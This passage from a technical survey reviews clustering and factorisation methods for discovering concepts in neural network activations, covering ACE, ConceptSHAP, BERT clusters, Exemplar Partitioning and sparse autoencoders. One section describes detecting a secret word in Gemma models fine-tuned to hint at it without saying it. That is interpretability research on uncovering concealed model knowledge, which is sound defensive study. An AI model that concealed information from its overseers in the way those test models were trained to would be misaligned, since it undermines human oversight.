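Trimming affects the human tests most. Participants saw examples only from the segments nearest to each centroid, at most 14% of the total, so the 99% figure applies to the cores of the clusters and is little evidence of how well k-means sorted the rest. Lambert, Soni and colleagues, in *Clustering for Explainability*, note that ACE needs trimming because its segments include irrelevant background. However, the tests on new photographs assigned every segment to a concept and still gave good results. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that the few incoherent concepts that survived trimming were never among a class's five most important.

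The remaining problem is that a resized segment looks unlike anything in the network's training data. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best with classifiers that tolerate changes in scale and shape. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) tested ACE on networks that had not been trained on ImageNet, using five segments per image and 12 clusters. On CIFAR, a dataset of small photographs, the clusters had almost no consistency and mixed pieces of background with random parts of objects. The paper attributes this to the networks, whose activations did not reliably reflect how similar the segments were. Using so few segments may have contributed, although the researchers had tried up to 15 and found that the pieces were often too small to be meaningful. The problem seems less serious with Inception-V3, because it recognised many of the images made of pasted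 segments, which were also unlike its training data.

### Completeness

Even if every cluster is coherent and important, the clusters together may leave out much of what the network uses. Yeh and colleagues proposed a score for this, called completeness, which measures how well the network could still classify images if it received only the concepts.

To compute it, they measure how similar each patch of an image is to each concept vector and set similarities below a threshold to zero. The result, v(x), lists which concepts appear where in image x. A small network g then tries to reconstruct the layer's activations from this list, and the rest of the original network, h, classifies the reconstruction. The completeness of a set of concepts is

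η = (accuracy of h(g(v(x))) − r) / (accuracy of the original network − r)

where r is the accuracy of random guessing and g is the best reconstruction available. For example, suppose a network that distinguishes 50 animals is 90% accurate, and 70% accurate when it receives only the concepts. Guessing is 2% accurate, so η is 0.68/0.88, or about 0.77.

A concept's contribution can depend on which other concepts are in the set. Suppose a network answers "yes" when an image contains either a cross or a circle but not both, and each shape appears in half the images independently. Knowing only whether there is a cross doesn't help predict the answer, and neither does knowing only whether there is a circle, so each concept alone has a completeness of 0. Together they have a completeness of 1. TCAV, which ACE uses for its ranking, could miss both concepts. Adding a cross raises the network's output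 for "yes" in images without a circle and lowers it in images with one, so the TCAV score would be close to 0.5, as it is for a random direction.

Yeh and colleagues divide the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory. The importance of concept i among m concepts, which they call its ConceptSHAP score, is

sᵢ = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! · |S|! / m!] · [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)]

where the sum is over every set S of the other concepts. This is the average amount by which concept i raises completeness when the concepts join the set one at a time in random order. In the example, whichever shape comes second raises completeness from 0 to 1, so each scores ½. The scores always add up to the completeness of the full set.

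Yeh and colleagues compared several methods, including plain k-means, PCA and two versions of ACE, one with square patches and one with ACE's usual segments. They made images containing up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours and positions. The labels depended on only five of the shapes, and each method had to return five concepts. Twenty graduate students looked at the ten patches closest to each concept and picked the shape they had in common. Each student saw the output of two methods, so eight people judged each method.

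| Method | Relevant shapes found (of 5) | Answers that agreed with the majority (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, segments | 2.75 | 4.75 |
| ACE, patches | 3.0 | 4.63 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| PCA | 3.88 | 4.38 |
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 |

People largely agreed on what the clusters showed, but on average the clusters missed between 1.25 and 2.25 of the five shapes that affected the labels. Some of ACE's concepts showed the same shape, and one of the k-means clusters showed an irrelevant shape. Plain k-means did better than chance, since five shapes picked at random would include 1.7 relevant ones on average. It also did better than ACE, which made 15 clusters and kept the five with the best TCAV scores. So ACE's ranking did not help here, perhaps because many of the labels depended on combinations of shapes, as in the example of the cross and the circle.

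Yeh and colleagues' method also had the highest completeness, both on these images and on the animal photographs. This is unsurprising, because the method searches for concept vectors that maximise completeness, while k-means never uses the network's output. When they removed completeness from their method's objective, its score dropped sharply.

High completeness is also easier to achieve when the task is simple. When a network classified film reviews as positive or negative, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Four concepts can't capture most of what the layer represents about a review, so completeness measures how well the concepts account for the network's output, not for everything in the layer.

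Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, connect completeness to how accurately a dictionary can rebuild the activations. They measure incompleteness as the typical error in the network's output when the best possible predictor receives only the concepts, and prove that

incompleteness ≤ L · (typical distance between an activation and its rebuilt version)

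where L is the most by which the rest of the network can magnify a difference between two activations. If a researcher rebuilds each activation as the centroid of its cluster, the typical distance is √J, the square root of the quantity that k-means minimises. With enough clusters, k-means could therefore guarantee a nearly complete dictionary.

The guarantee may have little practical use, because L can be very large and making J small can take an enormous number of clusters. Yeh and colleagues similarly note that small PCA errors in a middle layer can become large errors in the output. A large J also doesn't prove that the clusters are incomplete, since the activations may vary in ways that don't affect the network's output.

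### Clustering whole images

ACE needs photographs from a known class. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) instead clusters any collection of inputs by a whole layer's activations, without cutting up the images or using their labels. The researchers average each channel over all positions, so that an animal counts the same wherever it appears, and divide each channel by its largest absolute value, so that no channel dominates the distances. They found far fewer groups without the averaging.

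The researchers rejected k-means because it needs the number of groups in advance, and nobody knows how many concepts a layer has. They used HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups of at least five images and determines the number of groups itself. In the first layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, it put the ones that lean left, lean right and stand straight into separate groups. In ResNet50, a picture of a moving van belonged to a group of objects in nature at one layer, then to a group of vehicles at a later layer, and finally to a group of moving vans.

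One group in a late layer of a related network, ResNet50 V2, showed people holding fish. Almost all the training photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, show someone holding one, so the network may have learned the context along with the fish. As with the basketball jerseys, a researcher might not have thought to test for this concept.

In what Bäuerle and colleagues call an informal study, eight machine-learning practitioners mostly agreed on names for a selection of groups. Early layers gave fewer groups, and these were harder to interpret. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest that this is because images rarely share a whole combination of low-level features. For example, two pictures of dogs may have the same fur colour but different outlines and backgrounds. This is the problem of combinations described earlier, and a density-based algorithm doesn't avoid it.

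The groups also depend on the image collection. Larger collections generally gave more and finer groups. A group of night scenes appeared in the CIFAR-10 training images but not in the test images. Bäuerle and colleagues therefore recommend the method for exploration and say it can't provide a complete set of concepts or a quantitative evaluation of a network.

### Splitting a neuron into concepts

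Some neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things. In one layer of Inception-V3, neuron 35 responds to both apples and sports scenes, and neuron 27 responds to both toilet rolls and the faces of one dog breed. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) use clustering to separate these concepts.

For each neuron, the method takes the 100 images that activate it most and compares the whole layer's activations for those images. It merges similar images into larger and larger groups until the remaining groups are further apart than a chosen threshold. The number of remaining groups sets the number of clusters for k-means. After removing outliers and any cluster with fewer than five images, the method uses the direction of each cluster's mean as a concept vector.

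The images that most activate neuron 35 first formed three clusters: apples, sports and a few images with a net-like pattern. The last cluster was too small to keep. Only 52 of the 100 images remained at the end, so the concept vectors for apples and sports describe about half of what activates the neuron most.

To test the vectors, O'Mahony and colleagues collected the images that projected furthest along each one and gave eight people four odd-one-out questions each. The participants answered every question correctly and agreed with suggested labels 97% of the time. The questions covered the first eight neurons in the layer, which guards against picking only the best examples, but 32 answers is a small sample.

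These conditions favour clustering. The images with the highest activations probably each show one of the neuron's concepts very clearly, and a photograph rarely shows both apples and a football pitch. The analysis excludes weaker activations, where several concepts may be present at moderate strength. The distance threshold also affects how many concepts the method finds. For neuron 1, which responds to underwater scenes, a threshold of 14 to 17 separates scuba divers from scenes such as coral, while a threshold above 17 produces a single underwater concept. O'Mahony and colleagues see this as a useful way to control the level of detail, and suggest that concepts may vary continuously instead of being discrete.

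### Clustering in recent image methods

Recent methods use clustering at different stages. Bianchi and colleagues group the channels that are active in the same areas of a photograph to decide where to crop it, then use NMF to find concepts. Lambert and colleagues treat such groups of channels as the concepts themselves. Of the four clustering algorithms they tried, k-means gave the most compact and best-separated groups. But k-means optimises something close to compactness, and compactness doesn't show whether people would recognise the groups.

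*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) still uses cluster centroids as its concept vectors. It clusters the feature vectors from one layer with bisecting k-means, which repeatedly splits a cluster in two until there are as many as desired. The paper compares the result with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. For the class "grasshopper", the three top-ranked clusters shown were easy to label as parts such as the antennae, eyes and body, while the sparse autoencoder's concepts were harder to name. The paper presents this class as an illustration, and three concepts from each method can't show which method works better in general.

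Goldberg and colleagues test k-means, among other methods, for detecting labelled concepts. They use 1,000 clusters for individual tokens and 50 for whole inputs, because adding more clusters helped little. They also train a linear classifier to recognise the members of each cluster, and use the vector perpendicular to its boundary as an alternative to the centroid. CAVs are produced the same way, but from human labels instead of clusters. To score either version, they still need labelled examples to find the cluster that best matches each concept.

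## Clustering the activations of language models

Language models produce a separate activation for every token, so researchers don't need to cut up the input. Researchers also began clustering such activations long before they developed the methods for images. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, to predict the next word in sentences of two or three words. When he clustered its activations, nouns and verbs formed two separate groups. The verbs divided further by whether they require, allow or never take an object, and the nouns divided into animate and inanimate things.

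Nobody had given the network these categories, but they help it predict the next word. Verbs that require an object tend to be followed by different words than verbs that never take one, and words with similar continuations ended up with similar activations. So it isn't surprising that the clusters reflect grammar. Distinctions that matter less for predicting the next word may be harder to find by clustering.

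### Clusters in BERT

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, applied the same idea to a much larger model. They ran 250,000 sentences from news articles, about 5 million tokens, through BERT. To make clustering feasible, they kept about 210,000 tokens, dropping function words such as "the", words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times.

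They used agglomerative clustering, which starts with every activation in a cluster of its own and then merges two clusters at a time. Their rule, Ward's criterion, picks the pair whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between activations and their centroids. If two clusters have n₁ and n₂ members and their means differ by D, merging them adds

n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) · ‖D‖²

This is the variance formula from the discussion of k-means, multiplied by the number of activations. Agglomerative clustering with this rule therefore also tends to keep large, distant groups apart and to merge groups separated only by rare or weak differences. Dalvi and colleagues stopped at 1,000 clusters per layer.

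Three annotators looked at 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences their words came from. They counted a cluster as meaningful if its words were similar in meaning, grammar, spelling or position in the sentence. By this standard, 243 of the clusters (87.1%) were meaningful. The annotators agreed reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

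Some clusters were surprisingly specific. One contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and the closest cluster in the tree of mergers contained decimals used for sums of money. Land, sea and flying animals were in separate clusters. Another cluster contained "housekeeper" and "Maid" along with "Granny" and "Aunt", even where nothing in the sentence indicated that the housekeeper was a woman.

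Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with categories that linguists already use. They counted a match if at least 90% of a cluster's words carried the same label. Parts of speech matched the most clusters, at 30%, followed by capitalisation at 23%. WordNet, a database of word meanings, matched only 3.9%. When they merged the parts of speech into nine broad ones, 50% of the clusters matched.

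The same clustering does very well on coherence but much less well on match, partly because the clusters cut across the standard categories. One contained several verb forms that grammarians label separately, and another mixed singular and plural words for foods and plants. The standard for coherence was also generous. The annotators started with no list of labels and made them up as they went, ending with 174 labels for 279 clusters. Finding something that a group of words has in common is easier than picking out an intruder, which is what Ghorbani and colleagues asked their participants to do.

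The categories that matched also changed from layer to layer. Clusters of words with the same string of letters were most common at the input and became rarer in later layers, while clusters that matched parts of speech were most common in the middle and later layers. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) found a similar progression in several models and reported that its results held for different numbers of clusters.

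Dalvi and colleagues then tried to assign new words to the existing clusters. Choosing the cluster with the nearest centroid, as k-means does, was inaccurate, which they attribute to the clusters' irregular shapes. A linear classifier trained to recognise the clusters did better, reaching 75% precision on held-out words. The inaccuracy of the nearest-centroid method suggests that k-means would have divided the same activations differently, though not necessarily worse.

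### Which algorithms scale

Agglomerative clustering needs the distance between every pair of activations. For 200,000 activations, that means 20 billion pairs and, by Dalvi and colleagues' estimate, about 400 GB of memory. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) compared agglomerative clustering with two less demanding methods, k-means and the leaders algorithm. The leaders algorithm goes through the activations once. An activation within a set distance of an earlier "leader" joins that leader's group, and any other activation becomes a new leader. Hawasly and colleagues then replaced each group with its centroid and ran agglomerative clustering on the centroids.

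They measured quality by alignment and coverage. Alignment is the share of clusters in which at least 95% of the words have the same human label. Coverage is the share of human labels that at least one cluster matches at that threshold. The table shows the results for parts of speech in BERT's last layer, except that memory is averaged over the last three layers.

| Algorithm | Words clustered | Alignment (%) | Coverage (%) | Memory (GB) |
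|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative | 245,000 | 47.8 | 60.0 | 450 |
| k-means | 245,000 | 60.2 | 60.0 | – |
| Leaders, then agglomerative | 906,000 | 62.0 | 71.1 | 421 |
| k-means | 906,000 | 68.3 | 75.5 | 14 |

k-means was at least as good on the same data, and it could handle nearly four times as much data with a small fraction of the memory. The leaders algorithm was slightly ahead in a few other comparisons, mostly on a more intricate system of grammatical labels.

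These conditions were easy for clustering, however, because Hawasly and colleagues had first trained BERT to predict the same labels they later used to score the clusters. Training on labels can itself pull activations into clusters that match them, as in neural collapse. When they applied k-means to Llama-2-7B, which had no such training, alignment at layer 20 was only 27.5% and coverage 55.6%. Leaving out rare and very common words roughly halved the coverage, to 28.9%, so here too the choice of data affected which concepts appeared.

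High alignment also doesn't mean that each concept has its own cluster. Hawasly and colleagues made 600 clusters per layer, far more than there are parts of speech. Nouns could be spread over a hundred clusters, and each would count as aligned.

Another question is whether a model uses these clusters. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) explains a model's predictions using the clusters its activations fall into. In the last layer of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, 95% of the clusters contained only positive or only negative sentences, compared with 67% for Llama-2-chat.

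Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, tested more directly whether models use these clusters. They took the activation from which a model makes its prediction, removed the direction of the cluster it belonged to, and measured how much the model's confidence changed. They compared k-means and agglomerative clustering with their own method, in which a small network transforms each activation, the result is assigned to the nearest of about 400 learned vectors, and a second small network is trained to rebuild the activation from that vector alone.

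| Task | Model | k-means | Agglomerative | Learned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Film reviews | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.023 | 0.041 | 0.060 |
| Toxicity | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.123 |
| News topic | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.203 | 0.196 | 0.195 |
| Film reviews | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.090 |
| Toxicity | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.157 | 0.167 | 0.168 |

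With Llama, the k-means directions had less than half the effect of the learned ones on every task. With Qwen, the three methods were close on two of the three tasks. So k-means is simpler, but its directions can be less relevant to the model's output, and how much less depends on the model. With 500,000 tokens, k-means took slightly less time than the learned vectors (about 7 minutes, compared with 9) but used 17.5 GB of memory instead of 2.5 GB.

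### How Exemplar Partitioning works

Exemplar Partitioning, the method by Rumbelow that assigns each activation to exactly one region, is a version of the leaders algorithm without the agglomerative step. It works as follows:

1. Take a sample of activations and compute a centre, μ, which represents the large offset that they share.
2. Subtract the centre from every activation and scale the result to length 1, so that φ(a) = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖.
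3. Measure the cosine distances between pairs of activations in the sample, and set the threshold at a chosen percentile, p. With p = 1, two activations count as close only if they are closer than about 99% of pairs.
4. Go through the text collection. An activation within the threshold of an existing exemplar joins the region of the nearest one, and any other activation becomes the exemplar of a new region.
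5. Stop when a whole batch, usually 16,384 activations, has produced no new region.

An exemplar never moves, although the mean of its region's members changes as the region grows. Fixing the exemplars prevents the drift described earlier. It also ties every region to an actual activation and the text that produced it, whereas a centroid may lie where no activation ever does. A researcher can run an exemplar's text through another layer or model and see which region its activation falls into there.

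The number of regions depends largely on p, which the researcher chooses. In layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, p = 10 gave 203 regions and p = 1 gave 20,295. The number also depends on the text, and with the same threshold at layer 20, conversations produced 89 regions and computer code produced 42.

The method used 3.6 million tokens to build one dictionary of 5,796 regions, about 1,100 times fewer than were used to train the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that Rumbelow compares it with. The two methods do different calculations on each token, so the saving in computation is not necessarily as large.

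### Detecting named concepts with AxBench

AxBench tests whether a method can detect named concepts in text, such as "references to debugging processes and tools". For each of its 500 concepts, it has 72 texts that contain the concept and 72 that don't, plus 36 of each for the final test.

To score a text against a region, Rumbelow computed the cosine similarity between each token's activation and the region's mean, and took the highest value. She picked the region whose scores best separated the 144 training texts, and used it on the test texts. The table shows the average AUROC over all the concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, a version of the model trained to follow instructions.

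| Detector | What the labels were for | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Computing a direction | 0.946 |
| Linear probe | Computing a direction | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, 5,796 regions | Picking a region | 0.937 |
| Word counts | Training a classifier | 0.931 |
| SAE, best of 16,384 features | Picking a feature | 0.911 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, 226 regions | Picking a region | 0.889 |
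| SAE, the feature that gave the concept its name | None | 0.755 |

This is an impressive result for such a simple method. The method beat the best SAE selection, even though the concepts came from descriptions of SAE features, and came within 0.009 of probes that used labels to build their directions.

However, a classifier that only counted words, without using activations, scored 0.931. Most of these concepts are therefore easy to detect from vocabulary, and the test provides little evidence about concepts that lack characteristic words. Picking by labels also helps a great deal, raising the same SAE's score from 0.755 to 0.911.

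With 226 regions and 500 concepts, some regions must have served as the detector for more than one concept, but the average was still 0.889. A region can therefore detect a concept well without representing that concept in particular. For example, a region of text about programming might detect both debugging and databases if the texts without the concept being tested are about other subjects.

The test also scores each token by its similarity to the region's mean, whether or not the token belongs to the region, so the mean serves as a direction, much like a CAV. When Rumbelow used the exemplar instead of the mean, the score for 5,796 regions fell from 0.937 to 0.832. The AxBench results therefore support the claim that averaging a group of nearby activations often gives a useful direction.

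### What the regions leave out

Other tests use region membership directly. In one, Rumbelow described each text only by the share of its tokens in each region, then trained linear classifiers to predict labels such as sentiment, profession or programming language. The 90.5% mentioned earlier comes from this test.

| Regions | Accuracy relative to the full activations (%) |
|---|---|
| 203 | 82 |
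| 1,193 | 85 |
| 5,129 | 89 |
| 20,295 | 90.5 |

Adding more regions brings quickly diminishing returns. Increasing their number a hundredfold, from 203 to 20,295, closed less than half of the gap. With that many regions, the description of a text was almost nine times as long as an activation, which has 2,304 numbers.

The percentages also overstate how well the dictionaries did, because guessing would get some answers right. The full activations gave an accuracy of 95.9%, so the largest dictionary gave about 86.8%. If guessing is right half the time, the largest dictionary kept about 80% of the improvement over guessing, and the smallest kept about 62%.

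Rebuilding the activations was even harder. Rumbelow rebuilt each activation from the mean direction of its region and a single number for how far it extended in that direction. With 203 regions, this captured 53% of the variance. When she fed the rebuilt activations to the rest of the model, its output scored between 0.52 and 0.54 on two measures of how well its behaviour was preserved, where 1 is perfect.

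The RAVEL benchmark tests whether a method can change one attribute that a model associates with something, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as the city's language. With the same 203 regions, the score for changing the intended attribute was only 0.06, and the score for leaving the others alone was 0.49. The second score is weak evidence of success, since an edit that does nothing also leaves the other attributes alone. A larger dictionary might do better on both tests, but if each activation has only one region, there is no separate entry for "country" to edit.

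Rumbelow also checked how often the regions corresponded to features from an SAE. She compared the 100 tokens that scored highest for each region with the 100 that scored highest for each feature, and counted a pair as a match if the F1 score for their overlap was above 0.5. Even with 20,295 regions, only 6.7% of the SAE's features matched a region, and 10.9% of the regions matched a feature. The two methods therefore return very different dictionaries, but this comparison can't determine which is closer to the concepts the model represents. Each could have found real concepts that the other missed.

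The regions also depend on the order of the text. Suppose activations at 0°, 10°, 50°, 60° and 30° on a circle arrive in that order, and the threshold is 25°. Then 0° and 50° become exemplars, and one region contains 0° and 10° while the other contains 30°, 50° and 60°. If the activations arrive in reverse order, 30°, 60° and 0° become exemplars, and there are three regions.

To see how much this matters in practice, Rumbelow built dictionaries from the same text in five different orders and paired up their regions. She found that a simple statistic predicts fairly well which regions will reappear,

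D = log₁₀(n · c²)

where n is the number of members and c is the length of their average, which is 1 if they all point the same way and smaller if they are spread out. In the fifth of regions with the highest D, the means of paired regions had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83. In the lowest fifth it was about 0.6. A researcher with only one dictionary can therefore set aside the regions that are most likely to be accidents of the order.

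### Finding a hidden word

Clustering did better at a task where researchers had added one prominent concept to a model. Cywiński and colleagues made 21 versions of the language model Gemma-2-9B-it, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "book", without saying it. Rumbelow tried to find the words in the activations.

For each version, she built a dictionary from 500 conversations, using only the activations at the two formatting tokens that open each of the model's turns. These tokens are the same in every conversation, so differences between their activations can come only from the context and the model. She then ran the original model on the same conversations and looked for regions that contained activations from the trained version but none from the original. She labeled each region by listing the words whose vectors in the model's vocabulary were most similar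 to the region's mean.

In 17 of the 21 versions, at least one new region had the secret word among its top four words, and in 12 versions it ranked first. For "book" and "song", the lists contained related words such as "novels" and "musicians". Counting these as successes, the method worked for 19 of the 21 words. It failed for "rock" and "salt" at every layer Rumbelow tried.

Rumbelow could list the new regions without knowing the secret, but she needed to know it to choose the best one. When she instead looked only at the two regions where the trained version's activations most outnumbered the original's, the secret was among the top four words in 13 of the 21 versions. She also gave words from the top-ranked region to another model that had to guess the secret. This improved the guesses for "gold", "smile" and "moon" but made them worse for "chair" and "flag". For "chair", the region's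 words were "Sure" and "OK".

The layer mattered too. For "gold", the secret was at or near the top of the list from layers 28 to 36, but ranked below 20,000th at layer 20 and below 89,000th at layer 40.

This search had two advantages that most searches for concepts lack. Training had given each model a single secret that was relevant throughout the conversation, and comparing each model with the original removed almost everything else. Gupta and colleagues also needed such a comparison to find the weekday clusters.

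### Colour, language and grammar

Rumbelow explains what her method should miss. Suppose the activation for a colour word is the sum of a large component in a colour direction, a smaller one in a direction for the sentence's language, and an even smaller one in a direction for the word's grammatical role. A high threshold might give one region for each colour, with "red" and "rouge" together. A lower threshold would split each colour by language, and a still lower one would split each of those regions by grammatical role.

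"French" does not get a region of its own at any threshold. It appears only as a difference between regions, such as French red and English red, and each further distinction multiplies the number of regions, as it multiplied the combinations with k-means. A concept that is always weaker than the concepts it occurs with appears only when the dictionary is fine enough to separate all the stronger ones.

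Rumbelow tested this on Gemma-2-2B with 300 short prompts such as "40 (blue) red", where the number varied and the two colours always differed. She used the activation of the last token, so the final colour was prominent and the bracketed colour was in the background. With a high threshold, the method returned three regions, one for each final colour. With a lower threshold, it returned six, which largely matched the six ordered pairs of colours. No threshold gave a region for "blue in brackets".

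In a second version of the experiment, yellow appeared only in brackets. It never had its own region, but with a lower threshold it split the regions for red and blue in two.

The activations still contained information about the background colour. With three regions, the nearest exemplar always corresponded to the final colour, the second nearest to the colour in brackets, and the furthest to the missing colour. Hard assignment discards this ordering, though a researcher could preserve it by keeping the distances to all the exemplars.

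### Recursive k-means and the decoy test

Another 2026 experiment used ordinary k-means on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researcher ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded nearly 25 million activations from layer 20, then centred them and scaled them to length 1. After k-means divided a sample of a million activations into 64 clusters, the researcher repeatedly split each cluster in two until there were 2,048.

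Dalvi and colleagues clustered BERT's activations in 2022, and Hawasly and colleagues applied k-means to Llama-2-7B in 2024. The write-up, which names Rumbelow's work as the closest to its own, is therefore wrong to claim that there was no earlier research on finding a language model's features by clustering. By 2025, agglomerative clustering was established enough for *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* to use it as a baseline. An undated forum post, *Mechanistic interpretability through clustering*, also looks for meaning in groups of nearby activations in a small network that adds four-digit numbers, but it gives no measurements. The experiment with Qwen is still useful because it tests k-means against an SAE from the same layer.

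Even the first 64 clusters included recognisable groups such as adjectives, place names and drug codes. Some later splits also made sense, such as the division of a noun cluster into physical and abstract things, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. Others did not, such as the division of the verb cluster, which left forms such as "is" and "was" on both sides. The word "in" had several clusters, including one for "in" after a verb, one for medical texts and one for the start of a sentence. These clusters combine a word with its context, as Rumbelow's argument would predict.

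To measure coherence, the researcher used a version of the intruder test with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge. In each trial, the judge received two sets of 20 short passages, with one token marked in each passage. One set came from a single cluster and the other from 20 different clusters, and the judge had to pick the set from the single cluster. Over 500 trials it was right about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% when the sets came from the features of an SAE with 65,536 entries. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was already close to perfect with only 64 clusters.

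The researcher points out that the 18-point gap may reflect how the passages were selected more than how coherent the clusters were. The judge always saw the 20 highest-ranked passages. With 64 clusters, there were about 161,000 candidates per cluster, so the judge saw the top 0.01%. The SAE had about 39 candidates per feature, so the judge saw roughly half of them, including many where the feature was only weakly active. Earlier work had found that people often can't interpret such weak examples. As with the trimmed clusters of Ghorbani and colleagues, a high score for the activations nearest to the centroid is weak evidence about the other 99.99%.

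The test is also easier for clusters in which every token is the same word. If all 20 marked tokens in one set are "in" and the decoy set has 20 different words, the judge can answer correctly without reading the passages. Taking the decoys from other clusters that contain the same word would test whether the judge can tell "in" after a verb from "in" at the start of a sentence.

In the last part of the experiment, the researcher replaced the activation of a prompt's final token with one in the direction of a cluster's centroid, at the same distance from the overall mean as the original. One prompt was Java code ending in "import java". Normally the model continued with a package from the java family. When the researcher used the centroid of a cluster for the token "org", the model continued with packages whose names start with "org". The other prompt stopped mid-sentence, after the word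 "was". When the researcher used the centroid of a cluster for sentence-ending full stops, the model continued with a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

These examples show that a centroid can stand in for the members of its cluster well enough to change what the model writes next, which is some evidence of use. But there are only two examples, and each replaced the layer's whole activation at that token. Replacing it with the activation of a real "org" or a real full stop would probably have had much the same effect. RAVEL is a harder test because an edit has to change one attribute and leave the rest of the activation's content intact. The Qwen clusters were not tested on it.

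## Methods that let several concepts be active at once

k-means and Exemplar Partitioning give each activation a single dictionary entry. Factorisation methods instead write it as a sum of several entries, each with its own weight. They solve the same mathematical problem as k-means, which just applies a stricter rule.

### One formula, different constraints

Suppose a researcher has n activations of m numbers each and stacks them as the rows of a matrix A. The task is to find matrices U and V that minimise

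‖A − U · V‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between A and the product. The k rows of V are the dictionary. Each row of U holds the k weights for one activation, and multiplying that row by V gives the activation's rebuilt version. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, credit this view of concept extraction to a 2023 paper by Fel and colleagues, *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*.

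The methods differ in what they allow U and V to contain.

| Method | Weights (U) | Dictionary (V) |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | A single 1 in each row, zeros elsewhere | Any |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Any | Perpendicular directions |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative numbers | No negative numbers |
| Semi-NMF | No negative numbers | Any |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | No negative numbers, few non-zero | Unit directions, usually more than the layer has dimensions |

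For k-means, U · V replaces each activation with its centroid, so the formula gives n times J, where J is the average squared distance that k-means reduces.

The constraints matter because a good fit doesn't determine the dictionary. If R is any invertible k × k matrix, then (U · R) · (R⁻¹ · V) equals U · V, so a different dictionary can rebuild the activations equally well. Each constraint rules out most of these alternatives. Choosing a constraint therefore means making an assumption about how the network represents concepts.

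### One activation with two concepts

In an invented example, stripes add (4, 0, 2) to the activation of an image patch and grass adds (0, 3, 1). A quarter of the patches show only stripes, a quarter only grass, a quarter both and a quarter neither. A patch showing a zebra in long grass has the activation (4, 3, 3). The table shows how k-means and NMF rebuild this activation with two dictionary entries each.

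| Method | Dictionary | Weights | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | (4, 1.5, 2.5) and (0, 1.5, 0.5) | 1 and 0 | (4, 1.5, 2.5) | 2.5 |
| NMF | (4, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1) | 1 and 1 | (4, 3, 3) | 0 |

By the variance formula, splitting the patches by stripes reduces J by 5 and splitting them by grass reduces it by 2.5, so k-means with k = 2 splits them by stripes. Each centroid then averages patches with and without grass. The rebuilt activation therefore has half the usual grass component whether or not the patch shows any grass, so a striped sofa and a zebra in grass get the same rebuilt activation.

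NMF has only one solution here, apart from the scale of the entries, because each concept raises a number that the other leaves at zero. If both concepts raised all three numbers, several pairs of parts would fit the data perfectly, and NMF might return mixtures of the two concepts.

PCA can also rebuild every patch exactly with two directions, after subtracting the mean. But PCA's directions must be perpendicular, and the directions for stripes and grass aren't quite perpendicular, so PCA can't return both. Its first direction is stripes plus about a fifth of grass, and its second is grass minus about a fifth of stripes, so neither matches one of the two concepts.

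### ICE and CRAFT

NMF suits convolutional layers that end in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its parts can only add, so one can't cancel another, and each has to look like something present in some of the images.

ICE (invertible concept-based explanations) appeared in 2021 as an alternative to ACE. It replaces k-means with NMF and factorises the activations at each position of the layer's grid, so it doesn't need to cut photographs into segments and resize them. Putting a concept's weights back into the grid gives a map of where the concept appears. The method is "invertible" because a researcher can multiply U by V, run the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network, and see how often the prediction stays the same.

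CRAFT (2023) applies NMF to the activations of cropped photographs. It can also split a concept into sub-concepts by factorising the earlier-layer activations of the crops that show it most strongly. This is useful when a late layer has merged things that an earlier layer kept apart, as happens in neural collapse.

NMF did better than ACE's clusters in the FACE tests, but it doesn't guarantee parts that people can recognise. CRAFT and the method of Bianchi and colleagues both use NMF, yet CRAFT scored far lower.

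### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so a full dictionary also needs more entries than dimensions. There are then infinitely many ways to write any activation as a weighted sum of entries. SAEs are trained to favour sums with few non-zero weights.

An SAE consists of an encoder, which computes the weights z from an activation a, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the weights:

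z = ReLU(W(a − b) + c)

â = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here b is a shared offset, the d's are the dictionary's directions, and W and c are the encoder's own parameters. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

averaged over many activations. The second term is a penalty on the weights, and a larger λ makes more of them zero. The directions must have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by lengthening the directions and reducing the weights to match.

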